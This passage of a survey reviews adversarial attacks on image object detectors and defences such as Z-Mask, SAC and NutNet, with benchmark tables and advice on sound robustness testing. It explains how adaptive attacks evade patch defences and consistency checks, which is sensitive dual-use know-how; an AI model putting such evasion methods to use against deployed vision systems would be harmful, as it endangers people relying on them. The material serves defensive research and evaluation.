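| Detector | Defence | No patch | Random patch | Attack, 100 pixels | Attack, 150 pixels | Attack, 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none | 35.7 | 30.8 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
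| Faster R-CNN | Z-Mask | 35.7 | 30.1 | 33.5 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| SSD | none | 26.4 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| SSD | Z-Mask | 25.3 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| RetinaNet | none | 35.9 | 30.8 | 33.5 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| RetinaNet | Z-Mask | 35.5 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 32.6 | 30.5 |

Against the largest patches, Z-Mask restores every detector to about the performance it has with a random patch. The remaining loss comes from the parts of the image the patch covers, which masking cannot recover. The smallest patches did little harm even without a defence, and RetinaNet resisted all three sizes, so the evidence for Z-Mask comes mainly from the other two detectors with larger patches.

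Z-Mask also distinguished images in APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches, from clean images in COCO. Its AuROC was 98.6% for Faster R-CNN and 98.7% for RetinaNet, but other differences between the two collections may have made the task easier.

An attacker who knows about Z-Mask can add a loss term that keeps the activations low. Rossolini and colleagues tried this on a network that segments street scenes. Patches that did not trigger the alert no longer reduced the network's accuracy, which supports the idea that a patch needs strong activations to work. The researchers did not report the same test for an object detector.

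This argument applies less well to attacks that use the whole image. *D-square-B* (2020) presents an attack on classifiers that succeeds even though it limits how much internal activations change, rather than how much pixels change.

An attack can also work by weakening features. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that successful attacks on classifiers raise the activations that matter for the wrong class and lower those that matter for the right one. Z-Mask would probably detect the increases more easily. For example, if a layer sets negative values to zero and a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation lowered to zero has a standardised value of −0.5, while one raised to 13 has a value of 6. A feature-targeted attack that mostly suppresses an object's features may therefore be harder for Z-Mask to detect than one that adds new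 features.

### Tracking a patch from frame to frame

Z-Mask needs two passes through the network for an attacked image, because the deep layers reveal the patch only after its effect has spread. In *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*, Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) reduced this to one pass for video. They found that a patch activates a particular subset of channels even in early layers, a pattern that summing over all channels hides. Similarly, a few channels accounted for most of the damage in Coppola and Lee's experiments.

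ACAT first obtains a mask from a defence such as Z-Mask. For each channel, it subtracts the mean activation outside the mask from the mean inside. It then sets negative differences to zero and rescales the results to give weights between 0 and 1. If three channels average 9, 3 and 1 inside the mask and 1, 2 and 4 outside, the differences are 8, 1 and −3, and the weights are 1, 0.125 and 0.

In the next frame, ACAT uses these weights to add up the channels of an early layer, which makes the patch stand out. It masks that area of the feature map before the later layers process it, then updates the weights for the following frame. ACAT cannot track a patch that the first defence never finds.

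### Segment and Complete

A defence can also find a patch by its appearance. SAC, presented in *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), does this with a separate network placed in front of the detector.

The segmenter is a network that gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. Liu and colleagues first trained it on images with patches computed to attack a detector. They then used PGD to compute patches that attack the segmenter, and trained it on those too. This second stage needs neither the detector nor object labels, because the training program places the patches and their locations are therefore known.

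The pixels with a probability above 0.5 form a first mask, which may have holes or miss an edge. SAC completes it by assuming that the patch is a square in one of a few sizes. For every possible square, it counts the pixels where the square and the first mask disagree. If this count is at most a fraction γ of the square's area, SAC adds the whole square to the final mask. It then blacks out the masked area and passes the image to the detector.

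Suppose the patch measures 100 × 100 pixels, and the segmenter finds 7,000 of its 10,000 pixels and wrongly marks 500 elsewhere. The first mask then differs from the true square on 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 pixels, or 35% of the patch's area. If γ is 0.37, this difference is within the limit, so the true square qualifies and the final mask covers the entire patch. The final mask is guaranteed to cover the patch whenever the first mask differs from the true square by at most γ.

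In practice, SAC starts with γ at 0.1 and raises it only if no square qualifies, which weakens the guarantee. If the segmenter marks exactly a 75 × 75 square inside the patch, that smaller square qualifies immediately, so the search stops and leaves more than a third of the patch uncovered.

The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 COCO images, with a 100 × 100 pixel patch at a random position. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) flattens areas where neighbouring pixels differ strongly.

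| Defence | Clean | Attack on the detector only | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression and LGS lose almost all their benefit once the attacker takes them into account, but SAC loses only one point. SAC's thresholds have no useful gradient, so the adaptive attack computes gradients as if each threshold passed its input through unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried other versions of the attack and reported the strongest. The adversarially trained detector is a weak comparison because they could train it for only ten epochs.

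Most of SAC's resistance comes from attacking the segmenter during training. Under the adaptive attack, the detector scored 18.7 with a segmenter trained only on ready-made patches, 40.5 after the second training stage, in which the segmenter is attacked, and 44.0 when shape completion was added.

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 138 APRICOT photographs of printed patches, none of which they had used to train the segmenter. SAC reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches were generated using other networks and rarely worked even without a defence.

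### Eleven defences on the same patches

Tests that use different patches, detectors and measures do not show which defence is best. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore built a common benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to produce 94 types of patches, then applied these to photographs to make 94,000 images. The attacker had full access to each detector but did not target the defence in the main test.

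The table ranks nine defences by the average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over all detectors. Without a defence, this average is 30.7. "Worst case" is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it uses to find a patch | Mean AP | Worst case | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| PAD | large segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
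| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| LGS | strong local contrast | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | trained patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 |
| SAC | trained patch segmenter | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | high entropy in the pixels | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.42 |
| Z-Mask | over-activation | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.24 |

The top three methods are almost equal on average, but NutNet performs best in the worst case and is far faster than the other two. Even so, at 0.07 seconds per image, it can process only about 14 images per second. LGS, which dates from 2019 and needs no training, comes fourth, ahead of several much newer methods.

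Z-Mask ranks low on the benchmark despite near-complete recovery in its own tests, partly because its design assumes a convolutional network. It scored only 30.7 on the benchmark's one transformer detector, compared with 66.6 for NutNet. A defence can also lower a detector's score by masking the wrong area. YOLOv7 scored 65.1 without a defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender.

The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, provide certificates, and Zheng and colleagues tested them separately with a single attack. With one patch per image, YOLOv3 scored 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. NutNet therefore protects better against this attack but offers no guarantee against any other.

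Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patches. Defences that did well on digital images mostly did well on these photographs too, except PAD, which often misidentified people as patches.

### Why patch-finding accuracy is misleading

Earlier studies often judged a defence by how well its mask matched the patch. In the benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

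The overlap score (IoU) can be the same for a mask that is too large and one that is too small. If a patch has 1,000 pixels, a mask of 4,000 pixels that covers all of it has an IoU of 0.25. A mask of 250 pixels inside the patch has the same IoU but leaves three quarters of the patch uncovered. PAD tends to mask too much, while SAC tends to mask too little. Against a patch attack called T-SEA, the overlap was 23.9% for PAD and 21.2% for SAC, but AP for detecting people was 73.6 with PAD and only 48.8 with SAC.

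Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the AP of the attacked object instead. This measure is also closer to what a user needs, since outlining the patch perfectly is of little use if the detector still misses the person.

### Natural-looking patches

Some attacks use a generative model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog. The table compares two of these attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, with T-SEA and the attack by Thys and colleagues, whose patches look like abstract patterns. The values are average precision (AP) for detecting people.

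| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

The natural-looking patches are harder to catch than the abstract ones, but they do much less damage. SAC barely responds to them, and the other defences gain far fewer points on them than on the abstract patches. Even with no defence, the detectors score higher against the natural-looking patches than they do with SAC against the abstract ones.

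Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between natural-looking and abstract patches. This counts against the common explanation that defences miss natural-looking patches because they have less fine, high-frequency detail. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how differently two sets of images are distributed. The abstract patches were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were further away. A defence trained on abstract patches has therefore seen nothing similar to a natural-looking patch, such as a printed image of a dog.

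If this is right, training on more varied patches should help, and it did. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the benchmark's images raised AP by an average of 15.1 points over seven patch types. Much of that average comes from two types absent from the training images, particularly one on which SAC's AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3. On the five types in the training images, the average gain was 9.6 points. SAC gained less on the two natural-looking patches (about 7 to 8 points) than on T-SEA (about 20), though it also had less to recover. These results do not establish that distribution is the whole reason natural-looking patches escape detection.

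### Adaptive attacks on the patch defences

When Zheng and colleagues designed patches against each defence, the ranking of the defences changed. SAC was easy to bypass, although it had lost one point in the test by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues computed a separate patch for each image by PGD, the same method that produced the training patches for SAC's segmenter, while Zheng and colleagues optimised patches to work on many images. SAC's weakness on unfamiliar patches suggests that its resistance depends on the attack resembling those it was trained on.

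LGS was also easy to defeat, because an attacker can make the patch smoother. Z-Mask and Jedi were harder to defeat because both detect properties that a patch seems to need, and suppressing those properties weakens the attack. A second group's results therefore support Z-Mask's principle, even though it gives little protection to start with.

PAD was the most resistant, and DIFFender lost less than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness, which both make useful gradients hard to obtain. This resistance is weaker evidence of security than Z-Mask's case, because an attacker who estimates the gradients better may still succeed.

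### Comparing two models' answers

A faint perturbation has no outline for a mask to cover, but it may affect two models differently. Self-driving cars often run both an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which labels each object and marks its pixels. The August 2026 study *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the detector's boxes with the segmentation model's output.

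Two objects match if their boxes overlap by an IoU of at least 0.5 and their labels agree. With m matches, N_det objects from the detector and N_seg from the segmentation model, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matched shares:

C_det = m / N_det, C_seg = m / N_seg

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg) = 2m / (N_det + N_seg)

If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation model reports 8, and 7 match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects and only 2 match, C falls to 4/48, or 0.08. The defence flags an image when C is below a chosen threshold.

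The experiments covered 30 pairs, each combining one of six detectors with one of five segmentation models. Each model was attacked separately on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K, using PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Every pair recognised attacks with an AuROC above 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. Weaker perturbations were harder to recognise but also did less harm. At 1/255, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell only from 30.2 to 28.4.

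Attacks often transferred between models, especially those with similar backbones. The table shows the effect of a perturbation computed on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Model | Backbone | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (attacked directly) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Mask2Former | Swin Transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 |

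The defence can still work despite this transfer, because the two models fail in different ways. The pairs that reached 99.9% had similar ResNet backbones and R-CNN designs. The perturbation made Faster R-CNN report many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did, so few objects matched. These pairs also agree more closely on clean images, which makes a drop in agreement easier to see. When the attack transfers, however, neither model's output is usable, so the system can detect the attack but not identify what is on the road.

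An adaptive attacker can try to make both models fail in the same way. This was tested by adding a term to the attack's objective that rewards similarity between the two models' candidate objects before non-maximum suppression (NMS).

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
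| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models, with similarity term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack still ruins both models' outputs and raises the score to more than half its clean value. The AuROC was still 95% when almost all the weight was on similarity. The figures match those for a RetinaNet with a transformer backbone paired with a Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, so the test seems to cover only this pair, whose backbones differ. A shared backbone might make it easier to steer both models toward the same error, in which case the pairs that do best against ordinary attacks would be weaker against adaptive ones.

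In a physical test, a printed stop sign fooled the detector at 20 and 25 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised the sign and the system logged an alert in real time.

The score also depends on how many objects an attack affects. Suppose both models detect ten objects and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the detector alone. Nine objects still match, so C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the clean average in the table. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both models, C stays at 1. The PGD attacks in the study raised the loss for the whole image, which disturbs many objects at once and makes the inconsistency much easier to detect.

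## How robustness is measured

A detector's accuracy under attack depends on the test as well as the detector. In 2020, Chow and colleagues ran ten steps of TOG's untargeted attack, which lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 2.64. When Nguyen and colleagues ran ten steps of the same attack with a slightly larger budget, mAP fell only from 58.10 to 25.80. They tested on COCO instead of PASCAL VOC, used different weights and reimplemented the attack, and neither study shows which of these changes caused the smaller drop.

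### Five attacks under the same rules

Published attack results were hard to compare because nearly every study used its own test conditions. Some researchers used all of a dataset, while others used a subset or private video. Some reported mAP, while others reported a success rate that they defined themselves. Many never released their code, and the code that was released often needed incompatible software. One earlier evaluation covered 18 detectors and 13 attacks, but only two of the attacks were specific to object detection.

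In their evaluation, revised in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks on the 5,000 COCO validation images. They allowed at most ten queries, counting one each time the attack reads the detector's output. In a white-box attack, each query is one step. The budget was 10/255, except for DPatch and DPAttack, which add visible patterns with no per-pixel limit. CAT and EBAD are designed to transfer and can combine several networks. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

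| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 query | Faster R-CNN, 10 queries | YOLOv3, 1 query | YOLOv3, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10 | 58.10 | 52.80 | 52.80 |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.30 | 25.80 | 45.00 | 21.70 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.80 | 40.20 | 39.90 | 32.10 |
| TOG, fabrication | 51.40 | 45.00 | 45.60 | 38.30 |
| EBAD, computed on the same detector | 44.00 | 45.10 | 39.20 | 41.20 |
| CAT, computed on both detectors | 54.40 | 48.40 | 48.10 | 44.30 |
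| DPAttack | 46.80 | 46.50 | 45.00 | 45.00 |
| DPatch | 55.30 | 54.40 | 51.40 | 50.70 |

With one query, EBAD is the strongest attack on both detectors. With ten, TOG's untargeted attack is by far the strongest, and EBAD is slightly weaker than with one query. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that EBAD's pixel changes started at the limit of 10 and later shrank to about 5, which may explain why the extra queries did not help.

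DPatch looks almost harmless, but its original version used up to 200,000 iterations. Nguyen and colleagues consider that many unrealistic because a system could notice the repeated queries. This is a good reason to limit iterations when the attacker has to query someone else's detector, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can run any number of steps unnoticed.

A few of the percentages in the study also don't match its mAP values. For example, the loss given in the text for DPAttack on YOLOv3 is 22.68%, but a fall in mAP from 52.80 to 45.00 is a loss of 14.8%.

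### Do newer detectors resist attacks better?

Nguyen and colleagues then used EBAD to compute perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested every perturbation on all seven, using 500 images. One of the seven was GLIP, which is trained on images paired with text and can look for objects a user describes in words. The table gives the percentage of mAP lost.

| Detector | Attack computed on itself | Average for attacks computed on the other six |
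|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.44 | 9.96 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.83 | 5.10 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.38 | 4.41 |
| RetinaNet | 27.40 | 11.10 |
| FCOS | 18.27 | 6.62 |
| DETR | 8.01 | 7.85 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.85 | 4.58 |

The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 is the most vulnerable to an attacker with full access and the least vulnerable to one without it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not correlated. Attacks also transferred unevenly between detectors with the same backbone. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN reduced RetinaNet's mAP by 19.05% but DETR's by only 7.37%, although all three use ResNet-50.

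EBAD describes DETR as relatively robust, but later white-box tests contradict this. AFOG and the attention attack by Jayasundara and colleagues both lowered DETR's mAP by at least 90%, with a smaller perturbation budget. In EBAD's own results, the perturbation computed on RetinaNet lowered DETR's mAP by 8.81%, more than the one computed on DETR itself. Full access to DETR should give an attacker an advantage, so the attack computed on it probably used that access badly.

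Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger test on more than 20 detectors, with perturbations computed jointly on four older designs (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD). They also added random noise with the same budget of 10/255. The table shows the percentage of mAP that some of the detectors lost. Grounding DINO, like GLIP, is pretrained on images and text.

| Detector | Noise | Attack | Attack, small objects | Attack, large objects |
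|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32 | 23.29 | 33.04 | 20.94 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.54 | 25.47 | 33.20 | 26.87 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.78 | 9.88 | 23.25 | 8.32 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.94 | 6.33 | 16.07 | 4.31 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45 | 6.06 | 14.19 | 3.46 |

The three newer detectors lose much less than Faster R-CNN and DETR. Nguyen and colleagues suggest new architectures and larger training sets as possible reasons. The noise column shows that the newer detectors also tolerate ordinary disturbances better, so some of their advantage is not specific to attacks. The four networks used to compute the perturbations are also closer in design to the older detectors.

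Small objects are affected most in every row. The share of accuracy that Grounding DINO loses is about four times as large for small objects as for large ones, a difference that is not visible in its overall loss of 6.06%.

These figures measure transfer and are little evidence of how a new detector would perform against an attacker with full access to it. Computing EBAD on YOLOv3 and GLIP together raised the loss of one Swin-T version of GLIP only from 10.47% to 12.93%. But EBAD was also weak against DETR when it had full access to that model, so this small increase does not show that GLIP would withstand a better white-box attack.

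### DetecBench and the number of steps

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests many more detectors but uses simpler attacks. Its detection half, DetecBench, covers 61 detectors, most of them trained on COCO. The attacks are PGD and BIM. BIM takes the same signed steps as PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point within the budget. The budget is 8/255, and each step changes a pixel value by up to 2.55 levels.

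The benchmark measures mAP after different numbers of attack steps, from 0 to 20. Steps beyond about the tenth seem to have little effect. Each detector's score is the lower of its mAPs under the two attacks after 20 steps.

The number of steps also changes which detectors seem robust. Under one-step FGSM, most detectors with a higher clean mAP also kept a higher mAP under attack. Under the 20-step attacks, this relationship was weak at best. A developer who tested only with FGSM could therefore conclude that raising clean mAP also improves robustness, but the results of the 20-step attacks do not support that conclusion.

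Backbones explain the differences in robustness between detectors better than detection heads do, but only partly. Designs that use object queries, like DETR, had the highest clean accuracy, but they resisted attacks no better than other designs unless they had a large Swin Transformer backbone. TOOD, a one-stage detector, was among the more robust detectors with a Swin backbone and among the least robust with a ConvNeXt one. Transformer backbones as a group were only slightly more robust than convolutional ones, and the number of weights had a moderate effect.

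The ConvNeXt result seems to conflict with the adversarial training experiments by Li and colleagues, in which a ConvNeXt backbone was clearly better than a ResNet. But their backbone was trained on attacked images, while the one in TOOD had ordinary training. A backbone that performs badly without adversarial training may still be a good starting point for it.

DetecBench leaves out detector-specific attacks because many would need changes for each architecture. The study argues that general attacks are enough to rank detectors, even if they don't measure each detector's lowest possible accuracy. However, rankings can depend on the attack. Among twelve transformer detectors, DETA kept the highest mAP under plain AFOG but not under AFOG-V.

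The step size can distort a comparison too. *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) tested versions from YOLOv3 to YOLOv11 and found the large YOLOX models the most robust. Its PGD attack used budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the step size was always 0.1. With a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, one step exceeds the whole budget, so the search is as coarse as the one that made RobustDet look strong. The ranking may not hold under an attack with smaller steps.

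Apostolidis and Papakostas also call their tests black-box, although FGSM and PGD both need gradients. The attacks were white-box if those gradients came from the tested models, but if they came from a substitute model, the results measure how well the attacks transfer. The source of the gradients matters because the MobileNet version of YOLOv3 ranks last by one measure and first by the other.

### The Quality Corruption Index

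A detector that reports nothing and one that reports many false objects can both have an mAP near zero. The operator of the first would probably notice the failure, but the operator of the second might not. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, proposed the Quality Corruption Index (QCI) to tell the two apart:

QCI = 100 · (1 − mAP_attacked / mAP_clean) − DRR

The first term is the percentage of mAP lost. DRR, the detection rate reduction, is the percentage drop in the number of reported boxes.

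Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.50 and outputs 1,000 boxes on a set of clean images. An attack lowers its mAP to 0.10, a loss of 80%. If the detector now outputs 200 boxes, the DRR is also 80% and the QCI is 0. If it outputs 700, the DRR is 30% and the QCI is 50. Those 700 boxes need not be original ones, since the attack may have removed all 1,000 and created 700 false ones.

In April 2026, Kang and Baek applied the index to four spiking detectors. Neurons in a spiking network communicate in short pulses, which suits low-power chips. They ran ten steps of PGD on 1,000 COCO images. The table shows EMS-YOLO at three budgets, another spiking detector and, for comparison, the non-spiking detector YOLOv3-tiny.

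| Detector | Budget | mAP lost (%) | Boxes removed (%) | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 59.1 | 75.4 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 81.0 | 72.2 | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 92.0 | 29.0 | +63.0 |
| SpikeYOLO | 8/255 | 91.1 | 85.6 | +5.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 95.9 | 99.6 | −3.7 |

At 8/255, EMS-YOLO's mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but it still output 71% as many boxes as before, nearly all of them wrong. In one photograph, it output five boxes both before and after the attack, but the attack moved all five to places with no object, so an alarm based only on the number of detections would not go off.

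The index is negative at 2/255 partly because it combines two confidence thresholds. The box count includes only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, while mAP includes boxes down to 0.001. An attack can push correct boxes below 0.25 without changing their order much, so the count falls further than mAP.

The value of 63 also depends heavily on the attack. With 100 steps of PGD, the QCI at 8/255 fell to 5.6. With 100 steps of Auto-PGD, it fell to 0.4, and 89.0% of the boxes disappeared. A different loss gave a QCI of 18.9.

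Kang and Baek's attack, which they call untargeted, is a vanishing attack because it lowers the sum of all detection confidences. If a detector still outputs most of its boxes after ten steps, the attack has largely failed to make detections vanish, even though the detector's accuracy has collapsed. The longer attacks come much closer to removing all the boxes.

This also weakens their broader claim that untargeted attacks on ordinary detectors always make objects disappear. TOG's untargeted attack produced false objects in some photographs, and in DetecBench, PGD also caused Deformable DETR to detect false objects.

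The risk remains because an attacker can stop after ten steps. Of the four spiking detectors, only EMS-YOLO behaved this way. Kang and Baek suggest the behavior is linked to the features that make EMS-YOLO suitable for low-power chips, but acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause from a single model.

QCI can fall even when a detector has not improved. When Kang and Baek adversarially trained EMS-YOLO for 20 epochs, its QCI fell from +67 to −33, but its clean mAP also fell from 0.59 to 0.16, and its mAP under attack rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. Most of the false boxes disappeared because the detector was reporting far fewer boxes of any kind.

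### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the gradient is a poor guide to harmful perturbations. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes gradient masking as a defence that makes the gradient useless, for example by making it too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. Developers may do this unintentionally. The harmful perturbations still exist, but an ordinary gradient attack doesn't find them.

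Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before detection. A value of 44 becomes 40, and so does any value very close to 44, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. But raising the value by 2, to 46, makes the rounded value 50, so the detector receives a change of 10. The defence makes the attack appear to fail, even though it has made the detector more sensitive to this change.

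An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and apply it only when running the detector. Liu and colleagues did the same with the thresholds in SAC, their patch defence.

Masking can also distort measures that don't run an attack. The CLEVER score, for example, estimates how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. The 2018 paper used a staircase function, which is flat between its steps like the rounding above, to show that CLEVER's estimate is not a true lower bound. A certificate does not have this problem because it is a proof.

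*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that Mask2Former, an image segmentation model, looked slightly more robust than other models under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Under 40 steps at only 2/255, its accuracy fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a small version of another model, SegFormer. The researchers conclude that Mask2Former had seemed more robust only because it is harder to attack.

Spiking detectors raise the same concern. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and developers train EMS-YOLO with a smooth substitute. The smaller loss of accuracy under Auto-PGD also looks suspicious, since a stronger attack should normally do more damage.

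Kang and Baek give three reasons for rejecting gradient masking as the explanation:

- Perturbations from other detectors hardly affected EMS-YOLO, whereas masking often makes transferred attacks stronger than white-box ones.
- Adding a loss on the neurons' internal state increased the damage to EMS-YOLO but had no measurable effect on the other spiking detectors.
- More attack steps removed more boxes, so the gradients were at least useful for that goal.

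The third reason is the most convincing. The first is weak evidence because transfer between different designs is often poor anyway, and the extra loss in the second added only 2.4 percentage points to the share of mAP lost. Kang and Baek did not run the full AutoAttack suite, a standard set of varied attacks.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for it. Developers could use such metrics to detect unreliable gradients without anyone designing a new attack for every defence.

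### Adaptive attacks

Even with reliable gradients, an attack that ignores the defence can make the defence look more robust than it is. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its objective.

Context-consistency checks, a defence for detectors, failed such a test. They look for combinations of objects that rarely occur together, so if an attack relabels a car on a busy road as a boat, the check can raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks, ADC and ZQA, that evade these checks by choosing wrong labels that fit together. For example, the attack might relabel the car as a bus, which would not look unusual on a road.

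The ADC attack can work when the attacker knows the defence's architecture but not its weights, so keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect the defence. ZQA doesn't query the target detector. It estimates in advance which objects and labels are most likely to give a successful attack, then makes a single attempt.

JPEG compression failed similarly as a defence against patches, and Xiang and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have broken many others.

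A defence can also fail without an adaptive attack, as RobustDet did when Li and colleagues changed only PGD's step size. Testers should therefore check that the ordinary attack is working properly before adapting it to the defence.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) recommends that an evaluation also state how much effort an attacker who knows about a defence needs to break it. For a detector, this could be measured in steps, queries or hours of computation.

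### What a sound test reports

Testers should report the perturbation budget, the norm, the number of steps, the step size and the starting point. They should keep adding steps until the result stops changing and try more than one step size. They should also test several budgets, because the kind of failure can change with the budget, as it did for EMS-YOLO.

The report also states the attack's goal and uses a measure that fits it. For a vanishing attack, the measure could be the share of real objects missed, and for a fabrication attack, the number of false boxes. A test of a mislabelling attack should count how many objects received the label the attacker chose. Results by object size show whether small objects account for most of the drop in performance.

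Clean mAP has to be measured on the same images as mAP under attack, after the same preparation. Apostolidis and Papakostas resized all images to 640 × 640 pixels before attacking them, which lowered mAP even without an attack, so they correctly used the resized images as their baseline. An evaluation of a defended detector should report its clean mAP alongside that of the original detector. Repeated runs also help show whether a difference between two defences is real. Kang and Baek's clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs, so a smaller difference could be due to chance.

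A random-noise control uses the same images and perturbation budget as the attack. Xie and colleagues instead shuffled the finished perturbation, which matches the attack's strength more closely than random noise does.

Any test of a defence also needs to include an adaptive attack and describe what the attacker knew and which versions of the attack the testers tried. The reported result should be the lowest accuracy under any of those versions. Publishing the code and weights lets others try attacks that the developers missed, as Li and colleagues did with RobustDet.
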